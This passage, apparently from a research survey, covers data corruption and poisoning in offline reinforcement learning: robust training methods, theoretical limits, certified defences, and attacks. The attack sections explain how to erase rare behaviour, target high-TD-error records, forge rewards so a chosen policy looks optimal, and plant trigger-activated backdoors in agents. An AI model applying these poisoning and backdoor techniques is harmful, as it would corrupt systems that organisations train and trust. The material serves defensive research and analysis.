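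Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, built the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) with three defences:

- During training, it randomly blanks out some of the network's internal features, so that the policy does not depend too much on any one input.
- It gives each record a weight of exp(−βe²), where e is the error in predicting its action or reward. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves 99% of the weight and an error of 2 leaves 2%.
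- It replaces logged actions and rewards that differ too much from its predictions. It does not correct states, which have many more coordinates.

The tests of RDT mainly used small logs, with a tenth of the usual locomotion data and a hundredth of the usual data for a robotic hand. With random errors in 30% of the states, actions or rewards, RDT scored 57.8 on average, compared with 45.1 for the plain Decision Transformer, 31.1 for behavior cloning, 29.3 for RIQL and 3.8 for CQL.

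RIQL may have performed poorly partly because of how Xu and colleagues stored the data. They stored it as whole trajectories before corrupting it, so a corrupted state also appeared as the next state in the preceding record. Yang and colleagues' logs kept a second, uncorrupted copy of that state.

Another approach is to repair the log before training. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that even deleting exactly the false records did not fully restore performance. The resulting gaps hurt performance most in small logs, and sequence models could not handle incomplete trajectories.

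ADG uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. A detector trains on short windows of the log, with enough added noise to make clean and corrupted records look nearly alike, so that it does not learn the errors as if they were real data. It then estimates how much noise the middle record of each window contains. A second model trains on the records that look clean and repairs the others.

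With random errors in 30% of the states, repair changed the average scores over twelve tasks as follows:

| Method | Corrupted log | Repaired log |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 |

Plain IQL on a repaired log did much better than RIQL on the corrupted one. Adversarial errors were harder to fix, and the repair raised IQL's average only from 32.2 to 37.9. Liu and colleagues' theory assumes Gaussian errors, so it offers little assurance against an attacker who writes plausible-looking records.

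### Changing the optimiser

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, changed how the value network trains without altering the log. They suspected that false records lead training to solutions where a small change in the weights sharply increases the loss, so they used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flatter solutions. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

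Xu and Chen tested errors in the states alone and in a mixture of states, actions and rewards. The change raised IQL's average from 34.5 to 44.4 with random errors and from 22.5 to 36.0 with adversarial ones. RIQL's averages rose from 34.0 to 39.5 and from 38.2 to 40.1, but its score fell in four of the twelve individual comparisons, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper with adversarial mixed errors. Each result is an average of only three runs, and they chose the size of the weight shift separately for each body.

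Without the new optimiser, RIQL did not beat IQL on the random errors, and Liu and colleagues found the same in their test. Xu and Chen's mixture left out false next states, the errors RIQL helps with most. A defence's ranking can therefore depend on which errors the test includes and on how the log stores its states.

### A clean sample for comparison

The defences so far have to identify false records from the corrupted log alone. But an organisation may have some data it trusts, for instance from a supervised trial of a machine. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main log. The classifier gives each trajectory a probability d of being trusted, and the trajectory's weight in cloning is d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. A trajectory with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with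 d = 0.1 gets 0.11.

Across four simulated bodies, weighted cloning kept more than 80% of the performance it had with clean data when up to 60% of the trajectories were corrupted. Plain cloning lost performance roughly in proportion to the corruption. Cloning ignores rewards, so good results with false rewards are expected. The comparison did not include IQL or RIQL.

The theory gives an error bound that does not depend on the share of false trajectories, but only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − that share). The limit of 2 therefore covers corruption of up to 50%. In the experiments, the method earned returns above 10,000 on HalfCheetah even when every trajectory had false actions. That result is hard to explain, because the policy trains only on the main log, which then has no clean trajectories to weight more heavily. The return is also more than twice the roughly 3,900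 that Shin and colleagues' agent earned by plain cloning on HalfCheetah's medium log. The trusted set contained 20% of the expert trajectories, which is not especially small.

### Continuing online after corrupted training

Online training normally corrects errors learned offline, but a policy trained on a corrupted log can explore badly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that corruption also gives the policy's action probabilities heavy tails, so many poor actions keep a small chance of being chosen. This hardly matters in offline tests, where the policy takes its most likely action, but during exploration it samples from all of them. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, so a defence that helps the critic may make later exploration worse.

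The RPEX method builds on policy expansion, which freezes the offline policy, trains a new one beside it, and at each step uses the critic to choose between their two proposed actions. RPEX adds a term to this choice, (Q − V)/π(a|s), which subtracts the state's value V from the action's value Q and divides by the action's probability π(a|s). If Q is 1 below V, the term is −2 when the action's probability is 0.5 and −100 when it is 0.01, so rare, poor actions become even rarer. This improved performance by about 13.6% over ordinary policy expansion when both the original log and the new online data contained false records.

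### Tests from 2026

Recent benchmarks use "robustness" and "corruption" for several different problems. In *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), corruption means that 20–40% of the actions taken during data collection were random. The records are still accurate, because the robot took those actions and the log shows what followed. The paper's new method did best at every level of corruption on a task with one cube. In a large ant maze, ReBRAC, a relative of TD3+BC, did better at the lower levels, and the new method did better at 40%.

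Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026) study a problem closer to that of false next states in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*. They create extra training data by interpolating between neighbouring states, because their analysis shows that interpolation errors grow with the distance between states. They report that this reduces the damage from noisy transitions in the log.

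*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested 17 methods, not including RIQL or RDT, under 273 kinds of disturbance in deployment, such as noisy sensors or delayed commands. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Xu and colleagues had found that methods that withstand disturbances in deployment need not withstand corrupted training data. In their tests, RORL, an offline method designed to handle noisy observations in deployment, failed after training on a corrupted log.

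## Small changes to a log that ruin or redirect the policy

Yang and colleagues falsified 30% of the records in their logs, and they designed even their adversarial errors only to lower one critic's estimates. Someone who wants a particular effect on the trained policy may need far fewer false records. Deliberately changing training data to do this is called poisoning. Most of the evidence comes from simulated control tasks in which researchers played the attacker, so it shows how much harm a given change can do but not how often anyone makes such changes in practice.

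### Who can alter a log, and what they want

The people who train an offline agent often did not collect its data. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAFFLE* that anyone who can edit and publish a shared dataset, including its maintainers, could add false records. In some applications the rewards come from human feedback, and Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) warn in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a dishonest contributor could change only the rewards.

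The attacker may have one of three aims:

- Failure: the trained agent performs badly in general.
- A chosen policy: the agent does something specific, such as driving to a different destination.
- A hidden trigger: the agent behaves normally until the attacker shows it a particular signal. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and using it requires access to what the agent observes after deployment as well as to the log.

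Attackers also differ in what they know. Some studies assume that the attacker has the whole log and knows exactly how the learner will use it. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certified defences, still described poisoning an offline log without knowing the learning algorithm as an open problem. Several attacks below do not need that knowledge.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the offline problem relatively easy for the attacker, who has all the data at once. But a fixed log also helps the learner. Xu and colleagues note that an online attacker can mislead an agent so that it never collects examples of good behaviour. Examples already in a fixed log remain there however much the attacker changes the rewards.

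### Erasing rare behaviour

In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) altered 1% of the data by up to 5%, and the trained agents lost 90% of their return on average.

The attack by Zhou and colleagues exploits the repetitiveness of most logs. A driving log mostly shows a car going straight, with a few turns. A good policy needs those turns, so if an attacker alters their records to resemble straight driving, the agent has few examples from which to learn turning. The attack thus deliberately creates distribution shift by reducing the log's coverage of the good policy. The researchers grouped similar state-action pairs, looked for rare short sequences of groups, and altered those sequences to resemble common ones.

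The 5% limit is relative to the largest number in each state or action. If one sensor reads 10 and another reads 0.2, the second reading can change by up to 0.5, more than twice its original value.

These are the average returns of two of the four algorithms tested:

| Task | CQL, clean log | CQL, altered log | Cloning, clean log | Cloning, altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,132 | 263 | 744 | 62 |
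| Hopper | 3,158 | 234 | 3,450 | 226 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,822 | 513 | 4,017 | 400 |
| Lane driving | 191 | 30 | 384 | 70 |

For these results, the attacker first trained an agent on the clean log and grouped the records by the features its network had learned. Grouping the raw records instead gave an average loss of 83%. An attacker using raw records with access to only 1% of the log still reduced CQL's return on Walker2d from 3,132 to 952.

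### Testing the coverage explanation

Zhou and colleagues explain the damage by extending the concentrability coefficient from single actions to sequences. For each logged sequence of l steps, they divide the probability that the policy produces it by its share of the log, and they call the largest ratio C_τ. They argue that C_τ can be as high as Cˡ, where C is the coefficient for single steps, so their bound on the value error grows exponentially with l. If C = 2, Cˡ is 32 for five steps and 1,024 for ten.

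This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be far below it. Suppose a policy is twice as likely to turn as the policy that produced the log at one of five steps, and the two match at the other four. The ratio for a sequence that includes that turn is 2, well below 32.

The paper's own single-step bound, which is proportional to C, also gives a tighter limit. If the sequences start from states that the policy typically visits, applying that bound to each step separately limits the total error to a multiple of l · C. With C = 10 and five steps, the factor is 50 instead of 100,000. Another problem is that C_τ counts only sequences that the log contains, so an attack that completely erases a sequence could lower C_τ.

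The experiments measured returns, not whether value errors grew exponentially. Some results suggest that sequences matter, but the differences are small and could be due to chance, because each simulator used one fixed random seed. CQL lost 91% of its return when it trained on five-step targets and 86% with one-step targets. Altering five consecutive steps caused a loss of 85%, compared with 83% for scattered steps.

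Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them, although both remove the behaviour from the log, so missing behaviour does not explain all of the harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that altering the sequences also distorts the record of common behaviour.

The cloning results are the hardest to explain. Cloning has no Q-values, so a bound on value errors cannot explain its losses. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a different HalfCheetah log, larger adversarial errors in 30% of the states hardly affected cloning. Zhou and colleagues chose their records more carefully, which may explain some of the difference, but a 90% loss from such small changes needs independent replication.

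### Why some records matter more than others

A few false records can do a lot of damage because some records affect training much more than others. Statisticians measure a record's effect with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if that record counted slightly more.

For a Q-network, the loss on a record is ½δ², where δ is its TD error. With the target held fixed, the record pulls on the network's weights in proportion to

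|δ| · ‖∇Q(s, a)‖,

where ∇Q(s, a) shows how the Q-value responds to each weight. If two records have equally large gradients, one with a TD error of 5 pulls 50 times as hard as one with a TD error of 0.1. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that altering the records with the largest TD errors does the most harm.

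The full influence formula also includes the inverse Hessian, which accounts for how strongly the other data constrain the weights. Qiu and colleagues leave it out because computing it for a deep network takes too much computation. A table of values shows why it matters. If an entry depends on n records, giving one record slightly more weight moves the entry in proportion to δ/n, where δ is that record's TD error. A record with a TD error of 10 among 1,000 records has a relative influence of 0.01, while one with a TD error of 1 among two records has an influence of 0.5.

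Rare records can therefore be influential even when their TD errors are modest. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) reports the same pattern in estimates of a policy's value from a log. Transitions with few neighbours had much more influence on the estimate if they matched the policy's actions and led to rewards. This makes it more plausible that an attack on rare behaviour could work by changing only a few records.

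TD error is an imperfect guide for two other reasons. First, the formula describes giving a record more weight, not altering it. Adding 1 to a logged reward changes that record's effect on the update by the same amount whether its TD error was 0 or 10. Second, a large TD error can come from a noisy estimate. In online learning, *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) found that TD errors identified useful records well in a simple grid game but mixed noise with signal in PPO, a standard online algorithm.

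Qiu and colleagues tested their idea on Walker2d. These are the returns in the setting where their attack did the most damage:

| Change to the log | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,718 | 1,779 |
| Random noise | 3,152 | 1,746 |
| Harmful changes to randomly chosen records | 2,129 | 1,587 |
| Harmful changes to records with large TD errors | 929 | 1,291 |
| Harmful changes in proportion to TD error | 681 | 1,197 |

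CQL's return fell by 82% and IQL's by 33%. IQL's smaller drop fits Yang and colleagues' finding that weighted imitation protects the policy from bad value estimates. Robust IQL's Huber loss should also help, because it limits the influence of records with large TD errors.

The CQL results clearly support targeting records with large TD errors, but the IQL results are mixed. In three of the seven settings, altering those records harmed IQL less than altering random ones, with each record changed by the same amount. The source is a short technical report from December 2025 whose results table covers only Walker2d, so it is supporting evidence at most.

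### Making a chosen policy look best

An attacker may need to change only the rewards to install a particular policy. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for any target policy, some set of false rewards will make that policy look optimal to a simple learner. The learner uses the log to estimate the average reward and the next-state probabilities for each state and action, then calculates the best policy. The proof requires the log to contain every action in every state at least once.

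Their smallest example has two states and two actions. The agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. The log has one record of each action in each state, and γ = 0.9. The numbers are the same in both states:

| Action | True reward | True value | False reward | Value with false rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

With the true rewards, staying forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while moving once and then staying earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Swapping the rewards reverses the ranking, so the agent moves back and forth forever, even though the logged states, actions and next states are still correct.

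In this example, the attacker wanted the target action to be worth at least 1 more than the alternative. If the attacker needed a margin of only 0.1, rewards of 0.45 for staying and 0.55 for moving would be enough.

The general proof is similar. Suppose every target action gives a reward of 1 − γ and every other action gives −γ. Following the target policy forever then has value 1, while taking another action once and then returning to the target policy has value −γ + γ × 1 = 0. The target policy is therefore optimal, whichever states the actions lead to.

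An attacker would normally look for much smaller changes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general problem as finding the smallest change to the reward function that makes the target policy the only optimal one. An agent that treats the logged rewards as correct then adopts that policy.

Ma and colleagues also bound how large the changes have to be. Let Δ be the largest amount, in any state, by which another action's value exceeds the target action's, plus the lead the attacker wants the target action to have. No single reward has to change by more than ½(1 + γ)Δ. In the two-state example, Δ is 2 and the bound is 1.9, although a change of 1 is enough. Teaching a policy only slightly worse than the best one therefore takes only small changes, which helps an attacker who wants a subtle flaw rather than an obvious failure.

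In one grid task, Ma and colleagues' attack sent the agent along a different route. The square root of the sum of squares was 2.64 for the changes to the rewards and 21.61 for the original rewards. They also attacked a simulated vehicle's controller, which assumed linear motion and quadratic costs. By the same measure, the changes to its 400 rewards came to 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves. The typical change was about 0.04, compared with a typical reward size of 5.6, yet the vehicle drove close to the attacker's destination instead of its own.

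These learners use no neural networks or pessimism, and the attacker knows how they work. A pessimistic agent is harder to redirect because it prefers behaviour that the log supports.

Xu and colleagues' attack changes a log so that, among the policies it supports, good ones look bad and bad ones look good. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm will learn from the data. They report that the attack worked in most of their tests on D4RL logs, against algorithms including CQL, IQL and TD3+BC. Li and colleagues' finding that agents often tolerate wrong rewards therefore has limits. An attacker has more bad policies to promote when the log is varied than when it supports only good behaviour.

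### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

A backdoored agent can pass ordinary tests because it performs badly only when a trigger is present in its input. Gong and colleagues planted backdoors by replacing 10% of each log with false records. Each false record combined a state containing the trigger, an action likely to lead to low returns, and a high reward. In the driving task, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. For the robots, it was a particular set of velocity readings.

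They tested nine algorithms, including CQL, IQL, BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning. Without the trigger, the poisoned logs reduced performance by only 3.4% on average. These are the poisoned agents' average returns with and without the trigger:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger shown for 20 steps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,796 | 986 | 63.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,847 | 1,606 | 53.9% |
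| Walker2d | 2,172 | 903 | 64.7% |
| Lane driving | 167 | 50 | 47.4% |

The losses are averages of each algorithm's loss on a normalised scale, so they do not match the drops in average return. The gap is largest in lane driving, where the average return fell by about 70%. Twenty steps are 2% of a full robot episode and about 10% of a typical driving episode, but a few bad actions in a row can have lasting effects, for instance by tipping a robot over. When Gong and colleagues spread the 20 steps evenly over the robot episodes, the losses fell to between 13% and 28%. The same triggers had only minor effects on agents trained on clean logs, so the planted records caused most of the damage.

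Every algorithm was affected. CQL lost 49.5% of its return on average, and IQL lost 53.0%. Offline soft actor-critic had the smallest average loss, 44.0%, but it had hardly learned some of the tasks to begin with. IQL lost much less in the driving task, where its return fell from 420 to 379.

Pessimism discourages actions that are missing from the log, so it offers little protection when the log contains the harmful action, with a high reward, in states with the trigger. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) found that CQL, IQL and BCQ all remained vulnerable to poisoned data that resembled the rest of the log.

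Behaviour cloning lost 59.9% even though it ignores rewards, because it copied the harmful actions. Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer also learn to reproduce logged actions, and Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that changing rewards made almost no difference when they planted backdoors in these models.

More training on clean data did little to remove the backdoors. Gong and colleagues trained the poisoned agents further on the clean records that the false ones had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training. Performance with the trigger present then improved by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2d. This is probably because the clean records contain few or no examples of the trigger, so training on them does little to change the agent's response to it. Longer training might help more, but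 it would have the same limitation.

One standard detection tool identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents. Another found all the planted records in the driving task when the agent used CQL, but none when it used BCQ.

### Evaluating a policy with a poisoned log

An organisation that cannot safely test a new policy may estimate its value from logged data, which is called off-policy evaluation. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that poisoned data can distort this estimate too, which can lead the organisation to approve a bad policy or reject a good one.

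Some evaluation methods use Bellman targets, which carry errors in later states back to earlier ones. Others reweight logged episodes by how much more likely the new policy was than the behaviour policy to take the same actions. An episode's weight is a product over its steps, so small errors multiply. If false data lower the behaviour policy's estimated probability of the logged action from 0.5 to 0.4 at each of ten steps, the weight becomes more than nine times too large.

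Lobo and colleagues altered 3–5% of the states in several medical and control datasets. This made the estimated value of the best policy wrong by more than 340% in an HIV treatment task and more than 100% in Mountain Car, a simple driving task. Two methods that divide by the total weight of the episodes were relatively robust. Their attack relied on knowing the data, the policy and the evaluation method, and the value estimates were linear, so the results may not apply directly to deep networks.

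Evaluating the policy on data that the attacker could not alter would prevent this distortion, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor, because clean data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

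## What can be guaranteed when part of the log is false

A guarantee has to hold against every possible change to a given share of the records, whereas experiments with poisoned logs test only the attacks that researchers thought of. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that there is a limit to how strong such a guarantee can be, and that the best possible guarantee weakens as tasks become longer and more complex.

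### The rarest action sets the limit

Each task lasts H steps, with an average reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. In the tabular special case, every state-action pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs. The attacker sees the whole clean log and can replace a fraction ε of its records with anything, and the learner receives only the altered log.

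For any learning algorithm, there is a task on which the learned policy can fall short of the best policy by order d · H · ε. The proof relies on the attacker using the whole corruption budget on the state-action pair with the fewest records.

Suppose a log has 100,000 records, 1,000 for each of 100 state-action pairs. An attacker who can change 1% of the log can replace every record of one pair. An attacker who can change 0.1% can replace 100 records, a tenth of one pair's total. If rewards are 0 or 1, changing 100 of that pair's zeros to ones raises its average reward by 0.1. Spread evenly over all 100 pairs, the same changes would raise each average by 0.001.

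Suppose this pair averages 0.55 in the log, while another averages 0.5. The first pair may be worth 0.55, or it may be worth 0.45 and have 100 false records. Both cases produce the same log, so the learner has to make the same choice in both, and in one of them it loses 0.05 every time it acts. In the proof, the agent moves down a tree of states and then repeats one action at the bottom for at least about half the task, so the loss grows with H.

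An uneven log makes the limit worse, because its rarest pair makes up a smaller share of the records. The limit therefore holds even if the learner decides how to collect the data, as long as it doesn't know the task in advance. It also holds if the attacker changes only rewards. Extra records do not help, because the attacker can change the same fraction of them. This differs from the exponential lower bound for clean data, which concerns how many records a learner needs.

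In supervised learning, robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features. A supervised model that is wrong about one rare kind of input makes mistakes only when that input appears, but an agent that overrates one rare action may choose it at every opportunity. Zhang and colleagues describe the learner's problem as many separate estimation tasks that share one log, which lets the attacker concentrate on a single task.

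With 500 features, no useful guarantee is possible if 0.2% of the records in the log are false. Yet many of Yang and colleagues' agents still walked after training on logs in which 30% of the records were false. These results are compatible because the theorem covers a deliberate attack on the least documented action, in a task where the other records give no information about that action. Yang and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen records, and a network can also learn about an action from similar states.

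### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also designed a method that comes fairly close to the limit. The method, a form of fitted Q-iteration, works backwards from the last step of the task, using a robust linear regression that tolerates a small fraction of arbitrary records. Each step uses a separate part of the log, which keeps its targets independent of the records used to fit them.

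How well this works depends on coverage, measured by ξ, which is how well the log represents its least represented direction in feature space. In a table, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the log, and in general it cannot exceed 1/d. If ξ is above zero, the method's loss has one part that shrinks as the log grows and a second part, of order H³ε/ξ, that does not. With perfectly even coverage, the second part is of order H³dε, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H².

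That factor matters in practice. For 100 features and 10 steps, ignoring constants, the upper bound is below the highest possible return only when fewer than one record in 10,000 is false. The lower bound rules out a useful guarantee only when about one record in 100 or more is false. The two results do not settle what is possible between those rates.

When the log does not cover everything, the method also needs pessimism. It subtracts a penalty from each value, and in a table the main part of this penalty is about

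H · √(ε/ν),

where ν is the pair's share of the log. If 0.1% of the log may be false, a pair that makes up 10% of the log has a penalty of 0.1H, while one that makes up 0.2% has a penalty of about 0.7H. A further term in the full formula stops the penalty from growing without limit for even rarer pairs. An earlier penalty, from online learning, lacks this safeguard. In a simulation with three features and 1% false data, the earlier penalty was close to the largest possible error when coverage was good, but grew rapidly as coverage worsened.

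With the new penalty, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the log covers, even if the log doesn't cover the best one. The remaining gap grows with √(κε), where κ plays the role of the single-policy concentrability coefficient, so reducing the gap tenfold requires reducing ε a hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues think removing the square root would probably take a tighter penalty.

### Why the learner has to know how much is false

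The penalty contains ε, so the user has to specify how much of the log may be false. With full coverage, the method works without this information. Zhang and colleagues proved that with partial coverage, no method can do well on both clean and corrupted logs unless the user specifies which kind it is given.

The proof uses a one-step choice between two actions. Suppose a log has 1,000 records. A common action appears 900 times with an average reward of 0.5, and a rare action appears 100 times with an average of 0.6. If the log is clean, the rare action is better. But an attacker may have changed 20 of the rare action's rewards, only 2% of the log, from 0 to 1. In that case the rare action is really worth 0.4, and the common action is better.

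A learner that finds the best action in every clean log, given enough data, has to choose the rare action here. If the log is corrupted, it loses 0.1, and a larger log with the same proportions does not reduce the loss. If the attacker can replace every record of the rare action, the loss can reach 0.5. A learner that always allows for 2% corruption would choose the common action instead and lose 0.1 whenever the log is clean.

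The problem remains even when the log covers the best action well. In the corrupted case, the best action is the common one, which makes up 90% of the log. An online learner could try each action 500 times, and twenty false rewards would then shift an average by only 0.04, too little to reverse the ranking.

An organisation with only a log therefore needs outside evidence about ε, such as a check of sampled records against their original sources. A small sample may miss the false records. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random check of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of finding none.

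### Giving isolated records less weight

If the amount of corruption is known, a learner can limit the damage by giving less weight to isolated records. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for value functions that need not be linear. The attacker it considers acts during data collection, so one change can alter the rest of an episode. The paper measures the total corruption ζ by adding up how far the attacker shifts the Bellman targets.

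Since rare records can have an outsized influence on a fit, Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by

max(1, u/α),

where u is the record's uncertainty and α is a setting. To calculate u, they look for two candidate functions that disagree strongly about this record but agree closely on the log as a whole. In a table, u is initially about 1/√n for a pair with n records. With α = 0.1, a pair with 100 records has an uncertainty of 0.1 and keeps its full weight. A pair with a single record has an uncertainty of about 1, so its weight falls to a tenth.

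Reducing some weights raises the uncertainties, so the algorithm recalculates both until no divisor more than doubles in one round. Ye and colleagues prove that these approximate weights are good enough. The false targets can then shift the fit by only about αζ. A smaller α reduces this shift but also discounts more of the true records.

In the linear case, corruption adds a loss of order ζd/n, where n is now the number of episodes. If a fixed fraction of the records is false, this loss grows in proportion to ε, as in the lower bound, instead of √ε. The learner must know ζ, and its function class must satisfy realisability and Bellman completeness. The coverage requirement is less clear. Ye and colleagues say the data must cover a single policy, but *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) lists the result among those that need uniform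 coverage.

Ye and colleagues also built a practical version, which improved on the best earlier uncertainty-based method by 104% on corrupted logs. Ensemble methods often did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the 104% may be relative to a low score.

### More features than records

All these bounds become useless when d is very large. Tran and colleagues study tasks with more features than records, where only s of the features affect rewards and transitions and the learner doesn't know which ones. The log has to cover one good policy, and only in directions that involve few features.

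Simply adding sparse regression to value iteration may not work, even with clean data. The usual analysis subtracts a penalty at every state and action, and when the relevant features are unknown, that penalty has to cover too many possibilities. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, which is pessimistic about the value of a whole policy and needs no separate penalty for each action. The bound on its loss from corruption grows with √(sκε), while the corresponding earlier bound grows with √(dκε). With d = 10,000 features, of which s = 20 matter, κ = 1 and one false record in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), these factors are about 0.045 and 1.

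This result does not contradict the lower bound, because the tasks used to prove that bound have transitions that depend on every feature. The stronger guarantee also relies on a regression method that takes too long to run on large problems. The fast alternative has a squared regression error that grows with √ε instead of ε, so when 1% of the data are false, that factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

### From linear models to deep networks

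The lower bound also applies to deep networks, because it limits what any algorithm can infer from a log. It is less clear how often real tasks resemble the worst case. A network that generalises well can use records of similar actions to detect that one action's rewards look wrong. This is not possible in the tabular setting used in the proof.

The positive results are harder to apply to deep networks because they mostly assume fixed, known features. A deep network learns its features from the same log, so false records can distort the features as well as the values. It is also unclear what number should replace d, because the networks in Kumar and colleagues' Atari tests used far fewer independent directions than they had features. Ye and colleagues' theory allows nonlinear functions, but nobody can search exactly through all the pairs of functions a large network could represent.

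In 2021, Zhang and colleagues knew of no offline method with neural networks that was robust in practice. Robust IQL and later methods have since done well in experiments, but their theory does not give a useful figure for a particular trained network. Certificates are meant to provide such a figure, which is the number of changes to the log that a policy can withstand before its action might change or its reward might fall below a given level.

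### Training many policies and taking a vote

*COPA* obtains certificates by limiting how much of the training each false trajectory can affect. It divides the log into parts, for example 50, and trains a separate policy on each. In every state, the policies vote on the action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so changing one trajectory cannot move any others. For Atari games, the formula adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divides the sum by the number of parts, and uses the remainder to choose the part.

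Adding or removing a trajectory affects one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning action to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. Suppose the vote is 30 to 12, with eight votes for other actions. After eight additions or removals, the worst result is 22 to 20, so the action cannot change. A ninth could produce a 21–21 tie, which preserves the action only if the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

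This works with any training algorithm, and the attacker may change a trajectory in any way. But even a unanimous vote among 50 policies can withstand at most 25 changes, however large the log is. Splitting the log into more parts raises this limit but leaves less data for each policy.

The vote is much closer for some decisions than for others. In Breakout, where a paddle has to bounce a ball, the policies may disagree just as the ball arrives. *COPA* also tests adding up votes over several recent states. In one example, six policies split 3–3 in the current state, so a single change could alter the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies vote 36 to 6, and two changes would not alter the action.

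Adding up votes over time helps when the right action rarely changes, as in Freeway, where the agent mostly moves forward across a road. It hurts when the agent has to react quickly. These are average rewards for DQN on clean logs:

| Task | One policy, whole log | 50 policies, current state | 50 policies, last four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
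| Highway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

The single policy's Breakout scores varied greatly between runs, so it is uncertain exactly how much splitting the log lowered scores in that game. In these tests, voting on the current state withstood an average of 16.8 changes in Freeway, 7.2 in Highway and 2.1 in Breakout.

### Following every branch

*COPA* also calculates a lower bound on the total reward, because certifying individual actions does not show how much an attack could reduce that reward. One changed action can lead to states that the original policy never visits.

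For a given number of changes to the log, the search first finds every action that an attacker could cause in the starting state. It follows each action to the next state and repeats the calculation there, building a tree of possible episodes. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified bound. The search then allows more changes, adds the new branches and recalculates the bound.

This requires a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment, where each action leads to exactly one next state. The tree can also grow exponentially. The tests covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Without any attack, DQN policies voting on the current state earned 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so a 50% loss in Breakout means losing one point.

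When votes cover several states, finding exactly which actions an attacker can cause is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. *COPA* instead uses a larger set that is guaranteed to contain those actions. The resulting bound is valid but may be lower than necessary.

### Hiding each record's influence in noise

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in its training set. The technique also limits the effect of poisoned records, because if the trained model barely depends on any one record, changing a few records cannot change it much.

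Training draws random samples from the log, limits how far each record can move the network's weights and adds random noise to every update. To protect against changes to whole trajectories, it limits each trajectory's influence instead. Because the noise makes training random, the guarantee limits how much the probability of any outcome can increase. After a given number of changes to the log, that probability is at most e^ρ times its value under the original log, plus a small allowance δ. More noise reduces ρ, and more changes increase it.

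If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected return after training on the clean log, the expected return after poisoning is at least

e^(−ρ) · (J − bδ).

With J = 16, b = 40, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the certified return is about 9.7. If δ is negligible, the certified return is at least half the original only when ρ is at most about 0.69. Liu and colleagues obtained stronger certificates with Rényi differential privacy, which tracks privacy loss over many training steps more precisely.

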